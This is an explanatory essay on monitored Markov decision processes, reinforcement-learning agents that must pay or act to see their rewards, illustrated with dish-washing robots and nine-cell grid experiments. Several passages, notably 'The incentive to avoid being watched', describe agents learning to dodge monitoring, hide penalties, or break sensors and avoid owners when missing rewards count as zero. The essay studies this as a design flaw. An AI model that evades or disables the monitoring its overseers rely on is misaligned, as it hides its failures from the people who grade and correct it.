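# When a reinforcement learning agent must act to see its reward

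## Receiving a reward and seeing it are different things

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. Each action changes the agent's surroundings and produces a reward, a number that grades the action. Agents trained this way have played Go and poker at superhuman level, steered stratospheric balloons and managed the cooling of data centres. Nearly all of this work assumes that the agent sees the reward after every action. This suits a game, where the program that runs the game also keeps the score, but it suits a household less well, because the reward has to come from a person who may be out or an instrument that may break. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studied agents that see a reward only if they accept a penalty for seeing it. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi,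 Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) extended this to agents that may have to change something about their situation before they can see any reward.

### Two robots in a kitchen

Suppose a robot washes dishes at night in a dark kitchen, one dish per step. It earns 1 point for every dish that comes out clean and loses 1 for every dish that comes out dirty or scratched. It works by touch, and it always knows which dish it is holding and what it has just done to it. But it can check whether it earned or lost a point for a dish only if the light is on while it washes that dish. It loses 0.2 points for each step the light is on. If the light is off, it never finds out how many points it got for that dish.

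A second robot has the same job in a kitchen where the lamp doesn't help, because the dirt is a film of grease that only a hand-held sensor can detect. The robot must fetch the sensor from a cupboard down the hall, then hold it in one gripper while it washes with the other.

Both robots earn or lose points on every dish. Ten clean dishes in the dark add 10 to the first robot's total and ten dirty ones subtract 10, but the robot cannot tell which has happened. The *environment reward* is the number that defines how well the agent is doing, and the environment produces it at every step whether or not the agent sees it. The *observed reward* is what the agent sees. When the light is on, this is the environment reward. When the light is off, it is the symbol ⊥, which stands for an *unobserved reward*. A zero would mean that the dish earned nothing, whereas ⊥ means that the robot does not know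 whether it has gained or lost a point.

Parisi and colleagues describe a household robot that learns its chores from the feedback of a homeowner and smart sensors. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, nobody complains, but the spill is as undesirable as it would be with the owner in the room. They warn that a badly designed agent could conclude from the lack of feedback that all behaviour is equally good when nobody grades it, or that it can escape bad grades by avoiding the owner or breaking a sensor. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a human supervisor who leaves. The task has not changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

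Washing ten dishes perfectly earns 10 points in the dark but only 8 under the light. A robot that already knew how to treat every dish would therefore never turn the light on, but the light is the only way to find out. Suppose there are two kinds of dish, glasses and pans, and two ways to wash them, rinsing and scrubbing, and that the grades never vary. The robot can learn the right treatment for each kind by trying all four combinations once under the light. It loses 0.8 points for the light, plus whatever the wrong treatments lose. After that it can always work in the dark, because the light doesn't affect the grade a dish receives.

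### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The standard model of such a task is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). At each step the agent observes a *state*, here the robot's position and the dish in its gripper, and chooses an *action*, such as rinsing or scrubbing. The environment then produces a reward and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the probability of each new state depends only on the present state and action. At first, the agent doesn't know these probabilities or the rule that determines the rewards.

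Rewards that come later count for less. A *discount factor* γ, at least 0 and below 1, fixes by how much, and the agent's goal is to make the discounted sum

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

as large as it can on average. With γ = 0.9, a point that arrives ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 today; with γ = 0.99, the value that Parisi and colleagues used in their experiments, it is worth about 0.90. The setting matters a good deal for the dark kitchen, because the robot pays for light now and collects the benefit, in better-washed dishes, over all the steps that follow. A short-sighted robot may rightly leave the light off.

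A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each state. The *action value* Q(s, a) of a policy is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. An optimal policy makes these values as high as possible, and at least one exists whenever the sets of states and actions are finite, the rewards are bounded and the rules of the environment stay fixed. An agent that knew the optimal action values could act optimally by being *greedy*, which means taking the action with the highest value in each state.

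The agent does not know them, so it estimates them. The best-known method is *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of estimates and after every step revises the entry for the state s and action a just tried:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The formula blends the old estimate with a fresh one, made of the reward just received and the discounted value of the best next move. Suppose that the robot scrubs a pan with the light on, that its old estimate for doing so was 2, that it sees a reward of 1, and that the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 4. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 the new estimate is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 4) = 3.3. (The 0.2 for the light would come off the reward as well; the sum leaves it out to keep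 the arithmetic plain.)

When the light is off, the robot still has its old estimate, knows which state came next, and has a value for that state. Only r is missing, and ⊥ can't be added to 3.6. Every method for this problem must specify what to use in place of r.

The agent also has to decide which actions to try. *Exploitation* means taking the action that looks best on present estimates, and *exploration* means trying others in case the estimates are wrong. The robot may never discover that pans need scrubbing if it explores too little, but if it explores too much, it will keep rinsing pans long after it has enough evidence that scrubbing works better. A common compromise is *ε-greedy* exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise exploits. Usually ε shrinks over time. In an ordinary MDP, Q-learning provably reaches the optimal values if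 the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate falls on a suitable schedule.

The robot could scrub a thousand pans in the dark kitchen without seeing a single grade. It would still learn what happens next, for instance that scrubbing a pan leads to an empty gripper, but to learn what an action is worth, it must take the action with the light on. Parisi and colleagues conclude that an agent able to tell when its owner is at home could save its experiments for those hours and act cautiously for the rest of the day.

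### How an agent can change what it sees

The light switch and the hand-held sensor are two of several arrangements, which differ in how long the agent can see its reward and in who bears the cost of looking. The simplest is a request that covers one step. In the easiest test world of Parisi and colleagues, a grid of nine cells with a goal in one of them, the agent can add the action "monitor me" to any move. It then sees the reward for that move and receives a penalty of 0.2. It must repeat the request, and take the same penalty, to see the reward for the next move. Krueger and colleagues study requests of this kind, with a fixed penalty called the *query cost*.

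Another of the nine-cell grids replaces the "monitor me" action with a red button whose effect lasts. When the agent hits the button, rewards become visible and stay visible until it hits the button again, with a penalty of 0.2 for each step that monitoring is on. The agent hits the button using the same moves that carry it around the grid, so no action is reserved for monitoring. Some episodes (single runs of the task) begin with monitoring already on, and then the best policy turns it off on the way to the goal.

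An object that the agent must fetch and carry also has a lasting effect, but only after a delay. Kazemipour and colleagues mention carrying a special item as one condition for seeing rewards, and Parisi and colleagues mention collecting a device, whose battery may run down. Neither quantifies what the agent loses by doing this. The second robot washes nothing while it walks down the hall, and it loses the use of a gripper afterwards. With discounting, the lost time lowers the agent's return even if there is no penalty for using the sensor itself.

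When only some places have sensors, the agent sees its rewards only while it is within range of a working sensor. Staying in range may keep it away from its work. The household pays to install the sensors. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) give the example of a robot that waters house plants, and note that a moisture sensor for every plant may cost more than it is worth.

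Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, add two harder arrangements. In one of them the agent must carry out a correct sequence of steps before it sees anything. Each step costs 0.2 and a wrong one sends the agent back to the start, so that it pays in full for attempts that show it nothing. Progress through the sequence lasts from one step to the next, but the sight of a reward comes only at the end. In the other arrangement there are several experts whom the agent can ask, again for 0.2, and only one of them, chosen at random, is available at any given time. The answer is immediate and covers one reward. Whether there will be an answer is partly out of the agent's hands, as it is for any robot whose owner keeps irregular hours. (The same paper includes a monitor over which the agent has no control at all: it hides each positive or negative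 reward with a probability of 50% and always shows the zeros.)

The 0.2 in these test worlds is a penalty that the designer chose to subtract from the agent's score. It usually stands for a person's effort in providing the reward. Schulze and Evans, in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018), start from the human labour that goes into producing rewards, and suggest that a human need not supply a reward the agent can already predict. The penalty makes the agent take that labour into account. If the designer sets it to zero, the agent has no reason to save the person's time. Parisi and colleagues leave the choice open, and in their framework the number attached to being monitored need not be a penalty.

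The agent must reason differently depending on whether the effect is immediate or lasting. With a one-step request, it incurs the penalty and gets the information in the same step, so it can weigh one against the other. A switch or a sensor in a cupboard requires planning, because the robot learns nothing from the walk down the hall. The walk is worthwhile only because of dishes the robot has not yet picked up.

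### Sparse rewards, delayed rewards and hidden states

Three better-known problems resemble this one, and the first is *sparse rewards*. The first robot would face this problem if it got 10 points when the whole rack was clean and 0 for every dish before that, with the light always on without penalty. The task would be hard because a long run of zeros gives little direction, but each zero would be a true grade and the robot would see it. The usual remedy is *intrinsic motivation*, a bonus that the agent awards itself for, among other things, reaching unfamiliar states. In the dark kitchen, such a bonus might well lead the robot to try every treatment on every dish, but at the end of the night it would still not know which dishes came out clean. Parisi and colleagues grant that such bonuses may improve exploration but deny that they can replace the reward the agent has not seen. Plentiful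 rewards don't solve the problem either. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling describe a task in which the agent sees an informative reward at almost every step but can still settle on the wrong goal, because the few rewards that determine which goal is best stay invisible until it presses a button.

With *delayed rewards*, the agent sees its reward late. For example, the owner inspects the rack at breakfast and announces a score for the whole night, and the robot has to work out which of its actions earned it (researchers call this *credit assignment*). In the dark kitchen, the environment assigns a reward for each dish as the robot washes it, and turning the light on later does not reveal the earlier rewards. One could still try to treat this as a case of delayed reward, since someone usually finds the dirty dishes eventually. Parisi and colleagues consider this approach for their spilled water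 example, in which the owner comes home, finds the floor wet and complains. The complaint depends on something the robot did hours earlier, so either the reward no longer depends on the present state and action alone, or the state has to contain a record of the whole evening. That is awkward, though perhaps tolerable. A worse problem is that the complaint may never come. If the water dries before the owner returns, or if the robot spills only where the owner does not look, an agent that learns from complaints will learn that such spills carry no penalty.

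A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, models *hidden states*. The agent receives an observation that depends on the state without fully revealing it. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the agent can estimate the state better from all its past observations and actions than from the latest observation alone. In the kitchen, imagine a robot with a display that shows every point as it comes in, but whose gripper has lost its sense of touch, so it cannot tell a glass from a pan. When it scrubs something and loses a point, the loss is a hint that the thing was a glass. The robot in the dark has the opposite problem. It knows that it scrubbed a glass and that a pan comes next, and lacks only the grade. Because it knows what state it is in, it can still explore on purpose, including by going to the light switch. A robot could have both problems, and Parisi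 and colleagues note that the two models can be combined.

*Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger et al., 2021) describes a version of the hidden-state problem in which the agent learns how its actions relate to rewards without penalty, but is penalized each time it measures the next state. A robot in this setting would always know its reward, but would incur a penalty whenever it checked what it was holding.

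## A formal model with an environment and a monitor

In the dark kitchen, the dishes change from step to step, and so do the conditions that determine whether the robot sees its grades. Parisi and colleagues model each as a decision process. The *environment* is an ordinary MDP. The *monitor* has its own states, actions and rewards, and it determines what the agent sees of the environment reward. Together they form a *monitored MDP*, or Mon-MDP.

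### The parts of the definition

A superscript e marks whatever belongs to the environment, and a superscript m whatever belongs to the monitor. At every step the agent observes a *joint state* (sᵉ, sᵐ), such as a pan in the gripper and the light off. It then chooses a *joint action* (aᵉ, aᵐ), such as scrubbing the pan and leaving the switch alone. Five functions determine the result:

- Pᵉ(sᵉ′ | sᵉ, aᵉ), the environment's transition function, gives the probability of each next environment state.
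- Rᵉ(sᵉ, aᵉ) produces the environment reward rᵉ, possibly with some randomness.
- Pᵐ(sᵐ′ | sᵐ, aᵐ, sᵉ, aᵉ), the monitor's transition function, gives the probability of each next monitor state.
- Rᵐ(sᵐ, aᵐ) produces the *monitor reward* rᵐ, which the agent always sees. It is often a cost.
- M(rᵉ, sᵐ, aᵐ), the *monitor function*, produces the observed reward r̂, which is either a number or ⊥.

The agent receives r̂ and rᵐ. Its goal, however, is to make the expected value of

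(rᵉ₁ + rᵐ₁) + γ(rᵉ₂ + rᵐ₂) + γ²(rᵉ₃ + rᵐ₃) + …

as large as possible. This sum contains rᵉ, not r̂, so unseen rewards count in full, and the monitor function appears nowhere in it. Parisi and colleagues point out that every Mon-MDP therefore has an optimal policy, even one whose monitor function always returns ⊥. The monitor function only affects whether the agent can find that policy.

The monitor's transition function, Pᵐ, takes the environment's state and action as inputs, so the robot's position can determine whether it can take a sensor out of a cupboard. The environment's transition and reward functions, Pᵉ and Rᵉ, take no inputs from the monitor, so what happens to the dishes and what grade each one earns do not depend on whether the robot can see.

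The monitor function doesn't take the environment state as an input either. If a fixed sensor covers only part of the kitchen, the monitor state has to record whether the robot is in range, and Parisi and colleagues list the distance to a sensor among the things a monitor state may contain. But the probability of the next joint state is the product of Pᵉ and Pᵐ, so the two next states are drawn independently given the current joint state and action. The monitor state can therefore track the robot exactly only if the robot's moves never fail at random. On a slippery floor, the next environment state may be "slipped, still out of range" while the next monitor state is "in range".

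### A request, a switch and a carried sensor

In the three cases below, the environment state includes the dish in the gripper (a glass or a pan), the environment actions include rinsing and scrubbing, and the agent receives a reward of 1 or −1 for each dish. The simplest monitor responds to the agent's request to see its reward.

| Part | Request for one grade |
|---|---|
| Monitor states | off |
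| Monitor actions | ask, do nothing |
| Next monitor state | always off |
| Observed reward | rᵉ if the robot asks, otherwise ⊥ |
| Monitor reward | −0.2 if the robot asks, otherwise 0 |

Because there is only one monitor state, a request has no effect on later steps. A light switch needs a second state.

| Part | Light switch |
|---|---|
| Monitor states | on, off |
| Monitor actions | press, do nothing |
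| Next monitor state | the opposite state if the robot presses, otherwise the same |
| Observed reward | rᵉ if the light is on, otherwise ⊥ |
| Monitor reward | −0.2 if the light is on, otherwise 0 |

Suppose the light is off, and the robot scrubs a pan and presses the switch in the same step. It receives ⊥ for the pan and a monitor reward of 0. The light is now on, so if it next rinses a glass correctly, it sees a reward of 1 and a monitor reward of −0.2. The press takes effect one step late because the monitor function depends on the current monitor state. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling define their button this way. In the earlier paper, Parisi and colleagues made visibility depend on the next monitor state, so the agent sees the reward for the move that presses the button. Anyone comparing the two sets of experiments should know about this one-step difference.

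In those button worlds, the monitor's only action is to do nothing, and Pᵐ flips the monitor's state whenever the agent makes a certain move in a certain cell. Pᵐ also depends on the environment's state and action in the example of a sensor in a cupboard, where the state includes the robot's position and the actions include walking.

| Part | Carried sensor |
|---|---|
| Monitor states | sensor in cupboard, sensor in gripper |
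| Monitor actions | take, put back, do nothing |
| Next monitor state | "in gripper" if the robot takes the sensor while at the cupboard; "in cupboard" if it puts the sensor back there; otherwise the same |
| Observed reward | rᵉ if the sensor is in the gripper, otherwise ⊥ |
| Monitor reward | 0 |

The monitor reward is 0 throughout because fetching the sensor already lowers the environment rewards. If the cupboard is two steps away, a robot that could have washed four dishes correctly during the round trip gives up 4 points. If the sensor had a battery, the monitor state would include both the sensor's location and its remaining charge. In one of Parisi and colleagues' test worlds, the battery holds seven units and loses one for each step that monitoring is on. The table also assumes that the sensor doesn't interfere with the washing, which will turn out to be a strong assumption.

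### Looking is an investment

Under this definition, a robot that already knows every reward should leave the light off. The light changes neither the dishes nor their grades, so no joint policy can earn more from the environment than the best way of washing. The monitor reward is never positive, so no policy can earn more than 0 from the monitor. If the light is off at the start, a robot that washes in the best way and never presses the switch reaches both limits, and any policy that sometimes turns the light on falls short. The same argument applies to requests. In *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Schulze and Evans note that an optimal agent in a known MDP never accepts a penalty to see a reward.

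Now suppose that there is only one kind of dish, and that one of the two treatments always earns 1 and the other always loses 1, but the robot has no idea which is which. If it never asks, it can expect 0 from every dish. If it asks about the first dish, it expects 0 from that dish, loses 0.2 for the request, and earns 1 at every later step. The total is −0.2 + γ/(1 − γ), which is 8.8 for γ = 0.9. The request is worthwhile for any γ above 1/6. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling built all their monitored test worlds so that the optimal policy needs no monitoring, and they warn that an agent that stops observing rewards too early never learns that policy.

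If the light is already on, the robot may have to give up some reward to turn it off. Suppose it already knows its job, earns 1 per dish, and must spend a whole step pressing the switch. Leaving the light on forever is worth 0.8/(1 − γ). Pressing the switch is worth −0.2 + γ/(1 − γ), because the robot washes nothing during that step while the light is still on, then earns the full 1 on every later step. With γ = 0.9, pressing is worth 8.8 and leaving the light on is worth 8.0, so the robot should press. With γ = 0.8, the values are 3.8 and 4.0, so the optimal policy is to leave the light on.

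Parisi and colleagues call a Mon-MDP *invariant* when no such conflict arises, meaning that the agent can learn an optimal policy in it and some optimal policy is also optimal for the environment alone. The request example is invariant, since the robot can wash as well as possible without asking. Their button world is not, because an agent that starts with monitoring on has to turn it off, which takes a move that doesn't help it reach the goal.

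The argument for leaving monitoring off also fails if the monitor reward can be positive. The battery world gives the agent an extra point if it reaches the goal with an empty battery. The optimal policy is to turn monitoring on, waste time until the battery is empty (by walking into walls, for example), and then go to the goal, even though the agent has long had nothing left to learn from monitoring. The task is odd, but it shows that leaving monitoring off is optimal in other tasks because the monitor reward is negative.

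### Why the environment and the monitor are separate

The model separates the environment from the monitor because the environment reward Rᵉ depends only on sᵉ and aᵉ. An ordinary decision process could combine the light, the dish and everything else into one state, but it would not make this restriction explicit. Because of the restriction, a grade that the robot sees under the light is also evidence about the same treatment of the same kind of dish in the dark. Similarly, the household robot that has once spilled water in front of its owner can work out that spilling water is bad when the owner is away.

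The robot has four environment rewards to learn, one for each combination of two kinds of dish and two treatments. It can store them in a table, fill them in under the light, and use them at any time. An agent that treated "scrub a pan in the light" and "scrub a pan in the dark" as unrelated would have eight rewards to learn, and it could never see the four in the dark. Parisi and colleagues concede that such an agent might reach the same conclusions if its designers built in the right tendency to generalise from lit to dark. They regard building this in as a difficult task in itself, and it is hard to see what the designers would gain from it.

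The separation also lets an agent apply what it has learned about the owner's habits to new chores, or what it has learned about the chores to a house with no sensors. Designers can choose separately what the agent knows at the start about the monitor and about the environment. For example, it may know exactly how the lamp works but nothing about dishes. Kazemipour and colleagues show that an agent can learn faster when it knows the monitor's rules in advance.

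The model treats the monitor as a fixed process without aims of its own. Parisi and colleagues contrast this with *Bayesian persuasion*, a branch of economics in which one party chooses, for its own benefit, what another party finds out. An owner who withholds praise to make the robot work harder fits the Mon-MDP only if a fixed rule, based on the current joint state and action, describes when the owner withholds it.

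### A sensor that slows the robot

Seeing a reward often changes the work. Suppose the grease sensor is so heavy that the robot needs two steps per dish while holding it, but only one without it. The sensor's location then affects what the robot will have in its gripper at the next step. The table above put the sensor in the monitor state, but Pᵉ may depend only on sᵉ and aᵉ, so that encoding is no longer valid. An owner who mops up spills when at home causes the same problem, because the owner's presence affects how long the floor stays wet.

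The remedy is to make "sensor in gripper" part of the environment state and taking the sensor an environment action. The monitor state keeps a copy of "sensor in gripper" because the monitor function cannot depend on the environment state directly. Pᵐ can use sᵉ and aᵉ to keep the copy accurate, provided the robot never fumbles the sensor.

The model now describes the kitchen correctly, but the robot no longer has a reason to assume that the rewards it sees while holding the sensor also apply when it works without it. Scrubbing a pan with the sensor in the gripper and scrubbing it without the sensor are now different state-action pairs, and Rᵉ may give them different rewards. Leaving aside half-washed dishes, there are now eight rewards instead of four. The robot sees a reward only while it holds the sensor, so it can never see the four for washing without it. It needs those four most, because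 a robot that had learned the task would leave the heavy sensor in the cupboard.

A designer can assume that the sensor affects only the speed of the work, and have the agent keep a single estimate for both versions of each treatment. The robot can then learn as before. But this assumption is no longer part of the definition of a Mon-MDP, and it might be wrong. If the robot scratches more pans when it has to work with one gripper, the grades it sees with the sensor will be worse than those it would earn without it.

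Alternatively, the designer can leave the sensor in the monitor state, let the robot work at full speed in the model, and represent the slowness as a negative monitor reward. A robot that washes every dish correctly loses half a point per step by working at half speed, so the monitor reward for holding the sensor would be −0.5. This preserves the table of four rewards, but it is accurate only for a robot that makes no mistakes. A robot that gets every dish wrong loses 1 point per step at full speed and 0.5 at half speed, so holding the real sensor reduces its losses, but in the model it would increase them to 1.5. I expect this error to matter most early in learning, when the robot makes most of its mistakes and most needs the sensor.

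### Three conditions for learning an optimal policy

Parisi and colleagues prove that an agent can learn an optimal policy by using its own estimates in place of missing rewards. The proof applies to every Mon-MDP that has finitely many states and actions and meets three conditions.

The first condition is that the agent can get from any joint state to any other, so that if it explores for ever, it will visit each of them infinitely often. A robot that can drop its only sensor down the waste disposal breaks this condition, because afterwards it can never reach a state with the sensor in its gripper. A loss that lasts only until the end of an episode does not break the condition. In one of the paper's test worlds, for example, monitoring starts on and has a 20% chance at each step of going off for the rest of the episode, but it is on again when the next episode begins.

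The second condition is that for each pair of an environment state and an environment action, some monitor state and monitor action let the agent see the reward. If the agent explores forever, it must keep seeing that reward from time to time. It doesn't have to see the reward in every monitor state, so a light that is usually off can still meet the condition. A lamp that doesn't reach the corner sink breaks the condition if the robot washes some kinds of dish only there. The heavy sensor also breaks it once the sensor is part of the environment state.

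Kazemipour and colleagues consider this condition too strict for real tasks, and mention instruments with limited coverage and supervisors who are never available in the evening. The supervisor's absence matters if the environment state includes the hour, because scrubbing a pan at nine in the evening is then a separate state-action pair that nobody ever grades. If the state doesn't include the hour, the grades from the afternoon are enough. When the condition fails, there may be no policy that the agent could ever know to be optimal.

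The third condition is that the monitor is *truthful*, meaning that the observed reward is always either the environment reward or ⊥. The definition of the monitor function also allows it to return a wrong number, as happens when rewards are clipped to the range from −1 to 1, a common practice in reinforcement learning. Parisi and colleagues give an example with three states, A, B and C. Going back and forth between B and C earns 1 and −1, a total of 0. Going back and forth between A and B earns 2 and −10, a total of −8. After clipping, both round trips appear to earn 1 and −1, so the agent cannot tell that the second is worse.

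These conditions are sufficient, but the authors suspect that not all of them are necessary. For example, a sensor that reports every grade 5 points too high is untruthful, but it does no harm in a task that never ends, because it raises the estimated value of every policy by the same amount.

### Active reinforcement learning and partial monitoring

An ordinary MDP is a Mon-MDP with one monitor state, one monitor action, a monitor reward of 0 and an observed reward that always equals the environment reward. Active reinforcement learning uses the request monitor in the first table, with a query cost of c instead of 0.2. In the version that Schulze and Evans define in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, the agent has a fixed number of steps and doesn't discount later rewards.

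A Mon-MDP can drop several of the restrictions in this setting. Requests may fail, and the query cost may vary. Krueger and colleagues observed that keeping a person on call is expensive, and suggested a query cost that depends on the situation. A monitor state can represent this, so that asking costs, for example, 0.2 while the owner is awake and 2 while the owner is asleep. Two other restrictions of active reinforcement learning remain, because the monitor function applies only to the current reward. The agent sees a reward immediately or not at all, and it can ask only about its current action. Letting a robot ask in the morning about a pan it scrubbed at midnight would require a different model or a much larger state.

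*Partial monitoring* is an older theory of repeated choices in which the feedback may not reveal the payoff. For instance, a player may be able to see the payoffs of some options but not of others. Krueger and colleagues show how active reinforcement learning fits into this theory when there are no states and the agent repeatedly chooses among K options with unknown average payoffs. The agent can choose each option with or without a query, which makes 2K actions, and it sees the payoff if it queries and a blank if it doesn't. The theory classifies such problems by how quickly the player's losses must grow.

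Feedback in partial monitoring can be more varied than a truthful monitor's, since a signal need not be a payoff. In much of the literature, an opponent chooses the payoffs, whereas the rewards in a Mon-MDP follow fixed probabilities. But the standard theory has no states that carry over from one choice to the next, so it can describe a robot that asks about one dish at a time, though not one that walks down the hall for a sensor it will use later. Parisi and colleagues regard the Mon-MDP as a partial monitoring problem and, to their knowledge, the first for sequential decisions.

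## What the agent should make of a missing reward

Q-learning needs a numerical reward at every step, but an agent that cannot see its reward receives only ⊥. The three-state world that Parisi and colleagues use to explain clipping also shows how much the number substituted for ⊥ matters. Moving from B to A gives a reward of −10 and moving back gives 2, while the two moves of a round trip between B and C give 1 and −1. The agent can ask to see the reward for any move without penalty.

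Suppose the agent reads ⊥ as 0. It can then count any move's reward as 0 by not asking to see it, so its total appears highest if it asks only about moves that earn points. If it asks about the move from A to B but not the move back, the round trip appears to earn 2, while the round trip between B and C appears to earn only 1. The agent therefore settles on moving between A and B, and actually loses 8 points per round trip.

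If the agent asks about every move but the monitor clips the rewards, both round trips appear to earn nothing.

| Round trip | True total | Apparent total if ⊥ counts as 0 | Apparent total under clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −8 | 2 | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An agent can avoid the mistake about ⊥ by interpreting the symbol differently, but it cannot avoid errors from clipping this way because it sees a number after every move and has no sign that the number is wrong.

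### Three grids with nine cells

Parisi and colleagues compared five ways of handling ⊥ on three versions of their nine-cell grid. The agent starts in the top-left cell and earns 1 point for reaching the goal. An episode ends there or after 50 moves. In the *Simple* grid, the agent can use the "monitor me" action, which subtracts 0.2 points per request. The *Penalty* grid adds cells that subtract 10 points. The *Button* grid keeps the penalty cells but replaces the action with the button that switches monitoring on and off, and monitoring subtracts 0.2 points per step. The agent presses the button by moving down against the wall of the bottom-right cell.

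In all three grids, the best policy goes to the goal, avoids any penalty cells, and doesn't use monitoring. In the Button grid, the agent may have to turn monitoring off first.

All five methods are forms of Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration and a discount factor of 0.99. The researchers trained each one 100 times for 10,000 steps, with different random numbers each time, and a given method always arrived at the same policy in a given grid. Its failures were therefore not bad luck. Three of the methods keep a single table of values for joint states s and joint actions a, and update it by

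Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ x + rᵐ + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

where x stands in for the environment reward. They differ in what they use for x.

### Counting ⊥ as zero

The simplest choice is to set x to the observed reward if it is a number and to 0 if it is ⊥. In the Simple grid, the agent learns to ask only about the move that reaches the goal. In the Penalty grid, it walks over the penalty cells without asking, then asks at the goal. In the Button grid, it also walks over penalty cells, presses the button, and goes to the goal with monitoring on.

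In the first two grids a request doesn't affect where the agent goes next, so to decide whether to ask about a move, the agent only has to compare rᵉ − 0.2 with 0. It asks if the reward is above 0.2. A penalty cell appears to give −10.2 points and the goal 0.8 if the agent asks, and both appear to give 0 if it doesn't.

More training would not help, because Q-learning has correctly solved a different problem, an ordinary MDP in which every unwatched move really earns 0.

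Other constants fail in different ways. If the agent replaces every ⊥ with x = −10, it always seeks monitoring, because no reward it could see is worse than the one it assumes. With x = 1, it never asks to see its reward and never goes to the goal, because reaching the goal would stop it from collecting assumed rewards. In the Button grid, this agent avoids the penalty cells while monitoring is on, goes to the button to turn monitoring off, and then wanders for the rest of the episode, even through penalty cells.

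No constant value for a missing reward produces the best policy in the Simple grid. If the constant is below 0.8, the agent will ask to see the reward for its final move, because reaching the goal with the reward visible is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the constant is 0.8 or more, every unwatched move seems to earn at least that much, so the agent's estimated return is higher if the episode never ends.

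### The incentive to avoid being watched

The agent in the Penalty grid asks to see its reward only when the reward will be positive. Its observed rewards therefore include a 1 for every episode and no penalties, although it loses at least 10 points in each one. It behaves this way because it counts a missing reward (⊥) as zero, which is better than any loss, and not because its designers built it to conceal penalties.

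The same thing can happen in the dark kitchen. Suppose that scrubbing a badly burnt pan gets it clean half the time, for an average grade of 0, and that rinsing it never works, for an average of −1. With the light on, the robot sees these grades but loses 0.2 for using the light, so scrubbing appears to be worth −0.2 and rinsing −1.2. With the light off, both appear to be worth 0. The robot will therefore wash burnt pans in the dark, where it has no reason to scrub. If it rinses, it loses a point on every pan without finding out.

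This problem is worse when the agent's actions have a lasting effect on the monitor. An agent that counts ⊥ as zero appears to gain by breaking a sensor or avoiding its owner whenever the visible rewards ahead add up to less than zero. This is most likely when the agent is doing badly, which is also when feedback would be most useful.

### Skipping the update

In one method, the agent updates its table only when it sees a reward and leaves the table unchanged when it receives ⊥. It therefore learns only from true rewards, and it avoids the penalty cells when it can see its rewards. But in the Simple and Penalty grids, it asks to be monitored at every step. In the Button grid, it walks to the goal without turning monitoring off if monitoring was on at the start, and moves at random if monitoring was off.

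This happens because moving without a request always produces ⊥, so the value of every such move stays at its initial setting, −10 in these experiments. As the agent learns, the values of moves with a request rise above −10, and it then prefers to ask. In the Button grid, all the entries for "monitoring off" keep the same initial value, so they give the agent no basis for choosing one direction over another.

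The result therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of initial values. When Parisi and colleagues started all values at 1 instead, the agent in the Simple and Penalty grids never asked to see its reward and moved at random, because no move with a request could be worth as much as 1. The method also wastes information, because on a step with ⊥ the agent still observes the next state and the monitor reward, and both are useful for learning.

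(The habits of these two methods are not the same in every task. In the plant-watering task of Mohammedalamen and Bowling, with neural networks in place of tables, the agent that counted ⊥ as zero asked at every step, while the one that skipped updates asked only when it watered a plant. A reward model did better than either.)

### Separate values for the environment and the monitor

An agent can keep learning from monitor rewards while it waits for environment rewards if it has a separate table for each. One table, Qᵉ, contains values for environment states and actions only, and the agent updates it when it sees a reward:

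Qᵉ(sᵉ, aᵉ) ← (1 − α) Qᵉ(sᵉ, aᵉ) + α [ r̂ + γ max Qᵉ(sᵉ′, aᵉ′) ]

The other table, Qᵐ, contains the values of future monitor rewards. The agent updates it at every step, using rᵐ in place of r̂. It has an entry for every pair of joint state and joint action, because a move in the environment can change the monitor, as pressing the button does.

The agent still has to choose one joint action from two tables. In the *joint* version, it picks the action with the highest Qᵉ + Qᵐ, which produces the best policy in the Simple and Penalty grids. Qᵉ doesn't record whether the agent was watched, so a penalty the agent has seen for a move also lowers that move's value on unwatched visits. Qᵐ only discourages asking, since a move without a request never lowers the monitor reward, whichever direction the agent goes.

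In the Button grid, this version goes wrong in one situation. When the agent is in the top-left cell and monitoring is on, it keeps walking into the wall because that action has the highest sum of Qᵉ and Qᵐ. Qᵉ is highest for moving down, which starts the safe route. Qᵐ is highest for moving right, over the penalty cells, because that ends the episode soonest and Qᵐ does not include the penalties. Moving down makes this shortest way out two moves longer, which lowers Qᵐ by about 0.4 compared with moving right. Walking into the wall wastes one move, which leaves Qᵐ only about 0.2 and Qᵉ about 1% below their highest values.

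The underlying mistake is that the tables are based on different assumptions about the future. Parisi and colleagues isolate this mistake in an example with three cells in a row, where the agent starts in the middle. Moving left ends the episode with 1 point from the environment, moving right ends it with 1 point from the monitor, and staying put earns nothing.

| Action | Qᵉ | Qᵐ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
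| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The entry of 0.99 for staying in Qᵉ is correct if the agent goes left next, and the one in Qᵐ is correct if it goes right next. It cannot do both, so it stays where it is for ever and earns nothing. (The paper gives this monitor only one state and one action. By the paper's own definition its reward could not then differ between left and right, so the example needs at least one more monitor state.)

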